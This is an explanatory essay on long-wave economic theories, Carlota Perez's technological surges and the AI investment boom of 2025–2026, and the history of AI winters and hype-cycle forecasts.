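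Korotayev and Tsirel list several earlier spectral tests on national output that found no significant wave, by Casper van Ewijk, by Rainer Metz, and by Claude Diebolt and Cédric Doliger. Metz had reported long waves in 1992, in both European output and a world production index, but later withdrew the finding. Thomas Kuczynski thought in 1978 that his results for world production seemed to favour the waves, but admitted that his 60-year cycle might be random. Others, including Ernest Mandel and Goldstein, found faster growth in the upswings.

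Kondratiev's waves were always clearest in prices, but the price wave disappeared after the Second World War. Prices kept rising through the downswing of the 1970s and 1980s, when they should have fallen according to the earlier pattern. The theory therefore failed a test on new data, in the series where its evidence had been strongest. Kondratiev's supporters have since relied mainly on output and technology.

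### How many waves the record holds

If each wave lasts 50 years, fewer than five fit between 1790 and 2026, and the yearly figures on world output that Korotayev and Tsirel used cover fewer than three. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* notes that critics question whether the waves exist, arguing that there are too few observations for a rigorous spectral test.

Even if a wave is genuine, its period is hard to measure precisely from so short a record. A 52-year wave completes 2.6 cycles in 137 years, and a spectrum can't clearly distinguish it from a 68-year wave, which completes two cycles, or a 46-year wave, which completes three. A much longer record would narrow the range, but world output before 1870 is known only for scattered dates.

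The upswings in the table of waves begin about 58, 46, 52 and 43 years apart, using the middle of each range. These gaps are fairly even, but Slutzky got six waves of nearly equal length from random lottery digits, and the researchers who chose the dates expected a 50-year wave. Four intervals therefore can't establish a fixed period, and the next one won't be complete until the 2030s at the earliest. Some theorists, including Carlota Perez, have dropped the fixed period but kept the link with technology.

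Another complication is that the source of the waves seems to have changed. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, conclude that developing countries now produce the wave in world growth, whereas the richest countries used to. A wave driven by new technology should begin where people first adopt the technology, but fast growth in countries that are catching up can come from machines and methods that others have used for decades.

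### Forecasts of a sixth wave

Supporters disagree even about the current phase. Grinin and Grinin placed the years after 2008 in the downswing of the fifth wave, which they expected to last until the early or middle 2020s. Leo Nefiodow, whom they cite, thinks the sixth wave began in the late 1990s. *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory* forecast that the decade after the crisis would probably bring a worldwide expansion, which would be the second half of the fifth wave's upswing.

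In 2010, Korotayev and Tsirel wrote that the 2008–2009 crisis might have started a downswing, or might be a pause before a new peak in growth between 2018 and 2020. No such peak came, and world output fell in 2020 because of the pandemic. The downswing is therefore the better reading, but this gives the theory little support because it allowed for both outcomes.

Grinin and Grinin give the most detailed forecast, dating the sixth wave from the 2020s or 2030s to the 2050s or 2060s. They combine the long waves with their own theory of three "production revolutions" (agricultural, industrial and "cybernetic"). The cybernetic revolution began in the 1950s with automation and computers and is now in a middle phase, in which people mainly spread and improve existing inventions. They expect its final phase to start in the 2030s or 2040s, coincide with the sixth wave, and last until the 2060s or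 2070s.

Grinin and Grinin expect self-regulating systems to dominate that phase. These systems respond to feedback from their surroundings with little or no human control. Early examples are pilotless aircraft and artificial hearts. They expect the breakthrough to start in medicine, with robot surgery, implanted chips that monitor the body, artificial organs and gene therapy, and then spread to other fields. They expect medicine to lead because populations are ageing, people will pay for better health, and a shrinking workforce gives governments a reason to keep older people fit for work.

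In a later version, set out in *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2017) explicitly reject Kurzweil's extrapolation of exponential growth as too optimistic. They accept that technological progress has slowed, and argue that poorer countries and political institutions need time to catch up before another breakthrough can begin. Kurzweil's law does not allow for such a pause. But they base their explanation on a general scheme of history and do not measure how far the catching-up must go before progress resumes.

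Growth figures alone are unlikely to show which of the two views is right. In Korotayev and Tsirel's analysis, the long wave moves world growth up or down by at most half a percentage point. Annual growth should then average only about 0.6 points higher in an upswing than in a downswing. If growth otherwise varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two 25-year averages would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. It would therefore be easy to miss a real wave of that size, or to mistake random variation for one.

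The forecast's claims about technology are easier to check. Grinin and Grinin would be wrong if a technology that changed work in many industries spread widely before 2030, or if the next surge began outside medicine. Language models have come into wide use in programming and office work since late 2022, which is early for their timetable and has little to do with medicine. They could call this a late stage of the fifth wave, or an early part of the sixth, since their list of technologies includes robotics, information technology and cognitive science. The first answer would fit their scheme only if the larger breakthrough is still to come and medicine leads it. By the late 2040s, ordinary patients should be using many of the self-regulating treatments they describe. The forecast will have failed if those treatments are still rare by then while other industries have changed completely.

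A long acceleration with no slowdown in the 2050s or 2060s would favour Kurzweil. But Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev suggest in *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging* that the waves may disappear or change radically once the cybernetic revolution is complete. The absence of a seventh wave would therefore not refute their theory, so its main tests are the date and leading technology of the sixth.

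## Perez's technological surges and the AI investment boom

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan economist, explained long waves by a mechanism rather than a fixed period. While studying the energy crisis of the 1970s, she noticed that almost every product of the time relied on oil, electricity or petrochemicals. As she recounts in Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), she concluded that cheap microelectronics would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation. In the late 1990s she began studying who pays for such a change. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes a recurring sequence in which investors put too much money into a new technology, the market crashes, and other companies then use what the investors funded.

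Perez calls each sequence a great surge of development, which *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009) defines as the spread through the economy of a technological revolution and the best way of organising work around it. Unlike Kondratiev, she does not look for waves in prices and output, so the weak statistical evidence for his waves doesn't refute her theory.

### How each phase leads to the next

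Perez distinguishes two kinds of capital. Investors move financial capital quickly between projects in search of high returns. Production capital belongs to companies that make and sell things, and it grows as they expand.

A surge begins with irruption, when the previous surge has run out of opportunities. The older industries mature at about the same time, so further investment brings little extra productivity and few new customers. Products introduced late in a surge also saturate their markets faster. Air conditioning took 24 years from 1954 to reach 90% of new American cars, whereas radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took less than eight. Profits shrink, and investors with idle money become willing to back technologies that don't fit the old way of doing business.

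A frenzy then begins, in which early successes attract more money than the new industries can usefully absorb. Financial capital pays for infrastructure well ahead of demand. In passages from her 2002 book reprinted on the blog Stratechery, Perez describes two imbalances that make a crash likely. Wealth concentrates among the rich, which provides funds for investment but leaves too few buyers for mass-produced goods. Share prices also stop reflecting what companies earn.

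The crash ends the dominance of financial capital and leads to a turning point, usually a recession. The infrastructure remains, and people now understand what the technology can do. Public anger also gives governments a reason to regulate finance and spread income more widely. If they do, production capital takes over and the synergy phase begins, a "golden age" in which companies across the economy adopt the technology. Eventually markets become saturated, the surge matures, and investors again lack good uses for their money.

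Politics makes the turning point the least predictable step. Perez and Murray Leach (2022) point out in *Technological Revolutions* that Hitler, Stalin and the Western democracies all deployed mass production, but in very different ways. The crashes and turning points in the table come from the same work, and the opening events come from Perez's 2009 paper.

| Surge | Opening event | Main bubble | Crash and turning point |
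|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Arkwright's mill at Cromford | canals | 1797–1801 |
| Steam and railways | 1829, test of the *Rocket* locomotive | railways | 1848–1850 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's steel plant in Pittsburgh | infrastructure overseas, financed from London | 1890–1895 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, first Ford Model T | cars, housing, radio, aviation | 1929–1933 in Europe, 1929–1943 in the United States |
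| Information and telecommunications | 1971, Intel's microprocessor | internet and telecoms, later housing and finance | 2000–2003, then 2008 to an unknown date |

Perez's surges began 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart, and the first crash came 15 to 29 years after each surge began. Perez therefore predicts the order of events, but her model is of little use for predicting when they will happen.

### What survived the dot-com crash

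The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy index of American shares, fell 78%, from about 5,049 in March 2000 to 1,114 in October 2002. It then had to rise 4.5-fold to recover, which took until April 2015. Amazon lost 90% of its value, according to Kommersant's *Пузырь ИИ может лопнуть, а фундамент останется*, so its shares had to rise tenfold to regain their peak.

The technology's progress hardly slowed after the Nasdaq crash. About 400 million people used the internet in 2000 and more than 600 million in 2002. Roehner (2003), in a review of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, observed that chip prices were falling even faster than in earlier decades while the economy slowed. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 180-fold in the fifteen years the Nasdaq took to recover.

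Telecoms companies had also laid far more cable than their customers could use. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that this excess capacity supported the internet's growth over the next two decades. By 2021 more than four billion people were online, and some of the best returns now came from large, established companies such as Apple and Microsoft, as one would expect if production capital had taken over.

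British railways had gone through much the same thing. Their shares peaked in 1845 and lost more than half their value by 1850. Construction continued, because Parliament had approved the lines and shareholders had promised to pay for their shares in instalments. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850, and yearly passenger journeys rose from about 70 million in 1850 to more than 300 million in 1870.

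In March 2002 the economist W. Brian Arthur, quoted on Carlota Perez's website, used her theory to forecast that the build-out of the information revolution, its golden age, was still to come. The build-out did come, but Perez doesn't regard the years since as a golden age, because the gains went mostly to the rich and a second bubble ended in the crash of 2008. In the interview with Lebdioui, she blames governments for answering both crashes with "free money to continue the casino".

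### Breakthroughs within a single industry

In 1990 the management scholars Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman described a smaller cycle that can occur without a financial crash. A breakthrough opens an "era of ferment", in which new designs compete with the old technology and with one another. Producers and buyers then settle on a dominant design, which engineers improve gradually until the next breakthrough.

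Anderson and Tushman studied the histories of cement, glass and minicomputers. Where patents didn't prevent it, a single design usually became the standard. That design was never the original version of the breakthrough, and it performed worse than the best available at the time. Sales peaked only after the industry had chosen it. Most technical progress took place in the era of ferment, the period between a breakthrough and the emergence of a standard. This era lasted longer when the breakthrough made existing skills useless.

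This last finding seems to contradict Perez, who draws the life of a single technology as an S-curve, with slow change while the design is open and fast change once a dominant design exists. The difference probably arises because Anderson and Tushman followed the performance of the best machines, while Perez's curve shows how much of a technology's potential people have developed and put to use. The best machines can therefore improve fastest well before the technology spreads fastest.

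Three industries that make physical goods provide only weak evidence about software. It is also unclear how gradual improvement in the cycle would bring on the next breakthrough. Perez's explanation is that falling profits send investors looking for something new.

### AI in the fifth surge or a sixth

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) calls AI a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution. She had said much the same a few years earlier, when Wladawsky-Berger asked her whether AI was starting a sixth revolution (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). She defines a technological revolution as a group of closely related technologies, generally with a new infrastructure and a cheap input that every industry can use. She sees AI as a possible third leap within the information surge, after the microprocessor and the internet.

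Perez's closest parallel to AI is plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production. Plastics spread into every industry, replaced natural materials and destroyed the livelihoods of people who produced those materials, yet they remained part of the existing surge. Other midway technologies became more important later. Cheap steel appeared in the 1860s, during the railway age, and became the basis of the next surge. Perez accepts that AI could likewise help lead to a sixth surge, perhaps in combination with biotechnology and new materials.

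One of Perez's arguments against calling AI a new revolution is that it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors. But that reasoning would also rule out earlier revolutions, since microprocessors need electricity and the Model T needed steel, both from the third surge. Her better argument is that AI doesn't yet have a separate group of technologies around it. A supporter of the sixth-surge reading could answer that machine reasoning is becoming the cheap input and that giant data centres, with their own power supplies, are the new infrastructure.

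Some researchers already see a sixth wave that is not based on AI alone. Perez and Murray Leach cite Markku Wilenius, who describes an age of intelligent technologies that use materials and energy far more efficiently, and John Mathews, who sees renewable energy as the core of the wave.

Others think the fifth surge is nearly over. In *What They Don't Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School*, Naudé (2024) argues that the digital revolution delivered its main productivity gains in the late 1990s and early 2000s. He says that the easy opportunities had gone by about 2009, and that technology companies then promoted AI to keep profits growing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke (2026) similarly interprets the investment boom as a response to poor profits elsewhere and to the decline of American economic power.

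Naudé's productivity figures are stronger evidence than his dismissal of AI itself. He bases that dismissal partly on a remark, reported in 2019, that the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, and this is little evidence about the systems of 2026.

The late-phase and sixth-surge readings are compatible because, in Perez's model, one surge begins as the previous one matures. Thompson combined the two readings in 2021. He saw signs of maturity in products that saturated their markets within a few years and in companies with large profits but few places to invest them. His candidate for the next revolution was cryptocurrency.

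### Spending and revenue in 2025 and 2026

The spending looks like a frenzy. Daily Maverick's *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (2026) cites Bloomberg data on spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* gives lower figures for the four biggest. Timcke reports private investment in AI companies and the revenue of Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

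| Figure | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related capital spending by the major hyperscalers | $450–500 billion | close to $1 trillion | Bloomberg data; the 2026 figure includes spending still to come |
| All capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $410 billion | $725 billion | a count after first-quarter results; the 2026 figure is a plan |
| Private investment in AI companies worldwide | $345 billion | – | Stanford University's AI Index; not company accounts |
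| Anthropic's annual recurring revenue | – | $47 billion by mid-year | unaudited |

Expected spending has risen quickly. *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times in August 2025, put the four companies' spending on data centres at $750 billion for 2025 and 2026 combined. The Tom's Hardware figures add up to $1,135 billion, although they also include other kinds of investment.

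The revenue figures are much less certain than the spending. Timcke notes that leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish no audited accounts. Companies also usually calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, so it is not the revenue they actually received over a year. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Investors valued the company at about $965 billion in mid-2026, roughly twenty times the $47 billion.

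Some of the revenue is money that technology companies invest in AI developers, who then spend it on those companies' services. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese version of an essay by the investor Ruchir Sharma, treats this as one sign of a bubble, along with off-balance-sheet leases and other hidden debts that could add about $3 trillion over the next decade. Sharma expects rising interest rates in the bond market to end the boom.

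*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) estimates that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. By contrast, the Daily Maverick column claims that companies are building for demand that doesn't exist. It cites a forecast that the four biggest hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, will turn negative in 2027.

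A company can have negative cash flow even when there is demand for its services. Suppose it spends $100 million on a data centre that lasts five years. Ignoring power and staff, the centre costs $20 million a year, so if it brings in $29 million a year, it makes an annual profit of $9 million. But if the company spends $200 million on new centres in one of those years, its cash flow that year is minus $171 million.

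The risk is in the data centres still to come. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover everything companies have committed to for the next two years. Revenue would then be 2.7 times its current level. Since revenue already exceeds costs, yearly costs would be almost four times as high as now. If revenue grew by 30% a year instead, it would cover only about 63% of those costs.

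### What each reading predicts

Perez expects a crash before any golden age, and told the Financial Times that she had never seen it happen otherwise. She thinks cheap computing would then spread into ordinary industries if governments brought finance under control and steered investment, preferably towards green technology. Without such policies, she expects more inequality and political unrest.

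The sixth-surge reading puts the main crash much later. In earlier surges, the crash came 15 to 29 years after the opening event, so if ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was that event, the crash would come between 2037 and 2051. A bust before then would be a smaller, local bubble, like those Thompson says preceded the dot-com crash. If the fifth surge is instead near its end, productivity should disappoint even after AI becomes cheap, and investment should eventually move to some other technology.

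A crash in 2027 would therefore fit all three readings, and productivity outside the technology sector would better distinguish between them. A strong rise in that productivity over the following decade would favour Perez over Naudé. The sixth-surge reading would hold only if a new family of industries formed around AI.

### Five cases and movable dates

Perez has only five cases, and the fifth is unfinished. Roehner warned in 2003 against giving the model more adjustable features than it has cases, and noted that most of her tables were purely qualitative. If a crash had only a 50% chance of coming before each golden age, all four completed surges would still fit the pattern one time in sixteen. Perez also dates each golden age from the end of a crash, so the rule that crashes come first follows partly from her definitions.

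In a passage Roehner quotes, Perez describes her method as "genuine experiments in regularity". When she found a feature in one surge, she looked for it at the same stage of the others. That is better than collecting anecdotes, but the checks aren't independent, because she had already decided when each surge began and ended.

Roehner suggested adding cases by studying revolutions within single industries, such as nylon or jet airliners. Gildea has since done something similar, examining nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and finding about 200 booms that required physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. This strongly supports the link between frenzy and crash, but it doesn't test whether a golden age follows.

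The timing of the turning point is a more serious difficulty. Thompson points out that Perez's 2002 book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point. In 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s, and in 2022 she and Murray Leach still placed the present at the turning point. strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age* had suggested that the slump that began in 2007 might be about to end. Counting from 2000, this turning point has lasted 26 years, compared with at most 14 in the earlier surges.

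According to a summary of a 2022 essay by Perez, in *Articles and Blogs*, she gives six reasons for the golden age's delay, three in the nature of the technology and three in its context. The main ones are China and the separation of global finance from production. These reasons are plausible, and she never promised that the turning point would have a fixed length. But she offered them after the golden age had failed to arrive, and her theory is almost impossible to refute if the turning point can last indefinitely.

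Perez and Murray Leach argue that nobody can judge such schemes as correct or incorrect, because they are theoretical frameworks that answer different questions. This is a fair defence of using a scheme to organise history, but it does little to defend the forecasts that Perez also makes.

### Whether a crash would slow AI

Perez's golden ages depend on technology that survives the crash, as the internet did. Sharma also expects a bust to wipe out many of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups and a few survivors to continue the work. But he thinks the productivity gains may take decades to appear.

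AI may nevertheless be more exposed than the internet was. Timcke puts the computing cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at several million dollars, and cites unofficial estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4 and industry projections of $500 million to $1 billion for later models. Developers who lose money depend on investors to pay for training, and funding shortages held back AI research during the AI winters. AI chips also become outdated within several years, while railway embankments and buried cables remain useful for decades.

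After a crash, existing data centres would probably become cheaper to rent, just when developers found it hardest to pay for larger ones. Growth in the size of the biggest training runs would then slow first, while use of existing models could keep growing.

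## The AI winters

AI research has gone through booms and busts since the 1950s. Researchers usually date the first AI winter from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to about 2000. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvy, 2018) describes 1956 to 1996 as two booms, each followed by a bust, and traces the pattern to promises about what AI would do. Early AI had few paying customers, so researchers had to convince a handful of government agencies that a breakthrough was near. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers who had promised too much to win one grant felt they couldn't promise less in the next application, so they promised more.

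### The cuts of the 1970s

Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. The American government had spent about $20 million on it by 1966, when an expert committee called ALPAC found that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people.

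Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. Lighthill (1973) described the *Lighthill Report* as a lay person's view, formed after two months of reading and discussion. He saw respectable though disappointing results in automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He found much less to justify a third area, which he called "building robots". It included programs that played games or stacked toy blocks. Its supporters said it linked the other two areas and made AI a single field.

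Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans of 20 steps. A computer a million times faster can search plans only six steps longer. He observed that programs avoided this problem only when people built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow task. John McCarthy replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning.

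Lighthill was right to doubt the forecasts of his day. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He was too pessimistic about machines reading handwriting, which he thought "completely out of reach". Banks began using neural networks to read handwritten amounts on cheques in 1996.

British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the Science Research Council commissioned the Lighthill report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the main British centre for AI. If he is right, officials had decided on at least part of the cut before Lighthill started.

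In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. A 1969 law restricted the department to research with a "direct and apparent" military use, and Congress tightened the agency's rules again in 1973. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA also ended a five-year speech-recognition programme instead of extending it for another five years as planned. The programme cost $3 million a year and aimed to produce a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary. One system, HARPY, may have exceeded the target, but nobody had fully defined the tests in advance, and some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure.

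The first AI winter was mainly a British funding cut and a tightening of conditions at a few American laboratories. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI money for its three main universities did not "diminish much", and the field as a whole was growing. By Haigh's count, SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its growth thus rose from about 19% a year before the supposed winter to 23% during it. Membership costs little and can grow while grants shrink, but these figures do not fit a general collapse.

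### Expert systems and the crash of the late 1980s

The second boom was much more commercial and centered on expert systems, which apply if-then rules that engineers write after interviewing specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed for each computer order. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that XCON began with 480 rules and that DEC claimed it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who founded three companies, insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional's decisions.

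Feigenbaum also warned that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build intelligent computers, would let Japan overtake the American computer industry. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain and Europe set up their own programmes. By 1985, companies were spending roughly $1 billion a year on AI.

Expert systems proved expensive to maintain. A new rule can conflict with any existing one. A system with 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs that could conflict, and one with ten times as many rules has about a hundred times as many pairs. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Customers who had hoped to spend less on scarce experts had to hire other experts to maintain the rules, at wages that the boom had raised.

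Senator (2026) adds in *Implications for AI Research* that the systems could not learn and gave unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. Even correct answers often saved little work. For example, a program that diagnosed diseases well was of limited use to doctors because diagnosis is only a small part of their job.

The hardware business failed for a different reason. Several companies sold Lisp machines, workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. They had sold perhaps 7,000 by 1988. Sun, Apollo and other makers of general-purpose workstations could spread development costs over far more customers, and by 1987 some of their machines ran Lisp about as well for less money. A market worth about half a billion dollars largely disappeared within a year.

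DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing funds towards high-speed numerical work. Investors stopped backing start-ups as sales fell, and companies closed their AI groups or renamed them.

In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale asked an AI conference to imagine that within five years the autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would give up on its project, the start-ups would collapse and researchers would rename their projects to get money. He called this a worst case, and some of his colleagues were already calling it the "AI winter". Most of it happened, though Japan's project ran until 1992 and a few companies survived. McDermott's forecast was useful because he named the projects the boom depended on, so others could watch them.

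Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of university and company laboratories at about the same time and were also sold by start-ups. Databases became standard in business, and Oracle grew into one of the world's largest software companies. Both technologies had enthusiastic backers, so enthusiasm alone can't explain the crash. Most customers could run a database profitably with their existing staff, but few could do so with an expert system.

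### What fell and what kept improving

After the second boom, AI's reputation and conference attendance fell for much longer than the usual dates of the AI winter suggest. Total attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. By 2010 authors mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Nobody won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for AI between 1995 and 2010. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

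Chess Elo ratings offer a measure of performance over the same period. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* takes its ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose list starts in 1984 with a program at 1,631. The only data for earlier years are tournament results against people, which are on a slightly different scale, so only gains within each row of the table are comparable.

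| Years | Best programs, approximate rating | Gain per year | Source of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1978 | 1,500 to 2,000 | 45 | tournaments against people |
| 1978–1983 | 2,000 to 2,250 | 50 | tournaments against people |
| 1987–2000 | 1,920 to 2,610 | 53 | Swedish list |
| 2000–2005 | 2,610 to 2,810 | 40 | Swedish list |

Chess programs' ratings show no slowdown in either winter, and their gains in those periods were close to the long-run average. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level, around 800, to beyond the best humans at nearly 2,900, or 43 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018, which came in 2008 and equaled four years of ordinary progress. That study looked for sudden leaps,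 so the yearly gains are better evidence on whether progress slowed.

Much of the improvement in chess programs came from faster chips. The leading program of 1984 ran on a 4 MHz processor, and the leading program of 2005 ran on a 1,200 MHz processor. Chess programmers also relied little on AI grants. A team at Northwestern University wrote the strongest program of the 1970s, two researchers at Bell Labs built its successor, and companies sold chess computers to the public.

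Speech recognition depended more on research funding. The milestones in the table come from the National Research Council and, for 1984, from Haigh. They are not results on one common test.

| Year | System | Vocabulary | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1970 | typical systems | a few hundred words | pauses between words, training for each speaker |
| 1976 | DARPA's programme | 1,000 (target) | continuous speech, quiet room, limited subject |
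| late 1970s | IBM | 1,000 | continuous speech, about an hour per sentence |
| 1984 | IBM | 5,000 | a mainframe working overnight on each sentence |
| 1990 | Dragon Systems | 5,000 | continuous speech on a personal computer |
| 1997 | Dragon NaturallySpeaking | 23,000 | continuous speech on a personal computer, on sale to the public |

The vocabulary of continuous speech recognition systems doubled about every six years between 1976 and 1990, and about every three years from 1990 to 1997, in the middle of the second winter. These figures don't include the gains in speed or the drop in computer costs.

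But speech researchers always had a sponsor. IBM continued after DARPA stopped in the 1970s, and DARPA funded speech research again from 1984 until well into the 1990s. The chess and speech figures therefore show that progress can continue through a collapse in AI's reputation if someone still pays for the work. They don't show what happened to research that lost its funding, but machine translation suggests that it suffered. American funding for machine translation largely stopped after 1966, and the next large advance came only in the late 1980s, when IBM applied the statistical methods it had developed for speech.

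### How each winter ended

The first AI winter ended in Britain when the government, afraid of Japanese competition in computing, began supporting AI again in 1983 through Alvey, a £350 million computing programme. It had largely stopped supporting the field after the Lighthill report. In the United States, the winter ended as companies bought expert systems and the same fear led the government to fund AI.

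The second winter ended when researchers stopped trying to write down everything a system needed to know and instead trained it on data. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had shown how to adjust the connections in a neural network with several layers, a procedure called backpropagation. It needed far more data and computing power than most laboratories had. By 2012, the internet supplied the data and graphics chips supplied the computing power, and a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Companies then began to invest heavily.

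In a true cycle, the slump should help bring about the next boom. Haigh gives some support for this, arguing that the loss of faith in expert systems made room for other approaches. But IBM began its statistical work on speech in the 1970s, backpropagation appeared at the height of the expert-systems boom, and graphics chips became cheap because people bought them for video games. The busts therefore do much less to explain the booms that followed than the booms do to explain the busts. Nobody can infer from these two cases how long another winter would last.

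### The hype cycle's record

The consulting firm Gartner represents the pattern of boom, disappointment and recovery as a standard curve called the hype cycle. On this curve, a new technology rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to a "plateau of productivity". Every year, Gartner publishes charts that place dozens of technologies along the curve.

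The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had identified early and that then moved along the curve roughly as expected, including cloud computing and 3D printing. More than 50 appeared on only one chart. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

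These counts depend on how one judges whether a technology has followed the curve, and Gartner's vertical axis, expectations, has no unit. Observers can disagree even about where a technology is on the curve now. Senator, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, placed generative AI just before its peak, while Gartner had already moved it into the trough that summer. The curve describes a common worry about new technologies better than it predicts what they will do. If The Economist's estimate is correct, an investor who expects recovery after every trough will be wrong more often than not.

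### Forecasts of a new winter or a wall

Since 2019, several people have predicted that the present boom would soon end. In December of that year Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told *Wired* that the field would soon "hit the wall". He said the largest experiments cost seven figures and nobody could afford nine or ten. In January 2020 the BBC asked whether the field was on the cusp of another winter. OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later. Training costs have since risen as Pesenti expected, reaching an estimated nine figures for the largest runs, but investors have been willing to pay more than he thought they would.

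In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that larger neural networks would remain unreliable and that the field needed to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Progress continued with the release of ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March, although Marcus was right that larger models would still invent facts.

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that leading AI developers were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from larger models. The reports seem to have been right about that method. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API within months. But developers had found that they could also improve models by training them to reason at length before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model of this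 kind that did far better than its predecessors on difficult mathematics. Forecasters who expected AI as a whole to stall had wrongly assumed that the limits of one method applied to the whole field.

Disappointment with GPT-5 led to another round of warnings in August 2025. Marcus called the model overhyped, and in *The New Yorker* the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better. By early 2026 newer models were completing much longer tasks in METR's tests, and companies planned to invest more than in 2025.

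This record should make people sceptical of anyone who announces a winter after one disappointing release, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a winter will come eventually. If the chance of one were 10% every year, seven years without a winter would still happen almost half the time.

### What is different in 2026

AI now earns far more money from far more customers. The $1 billion that companies spent on it in 1985 is worth about $3 billion today. Senator cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put corporate investment at more than $252 billion in 2024. According to the same source, 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. A research council or a single defence agency could no longer cause a winter by cutting its grants.

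Lisp machines lost to general-purpose computers, which had a larger market to pay for their development. Today AI itself provides most of the demand for the most advanced chips, so a cheaper mass-market product is less likely to overtake them in the same way. The chips' makers are instead more exposed to a fall in AI spending.

Some of the older weaknesses remain. Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. The finding comes from a small sample and counts a pilot as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profits, so the true failure rate may be much lower. Still, many companies in the 1980s also bought a promising technology before they knew how to use it profitably. Research has also shifted quickly towards a single approach. At the main American AI conference, the number of papers with large language models in the title rose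 from two in 2023 to 264 in 2025.

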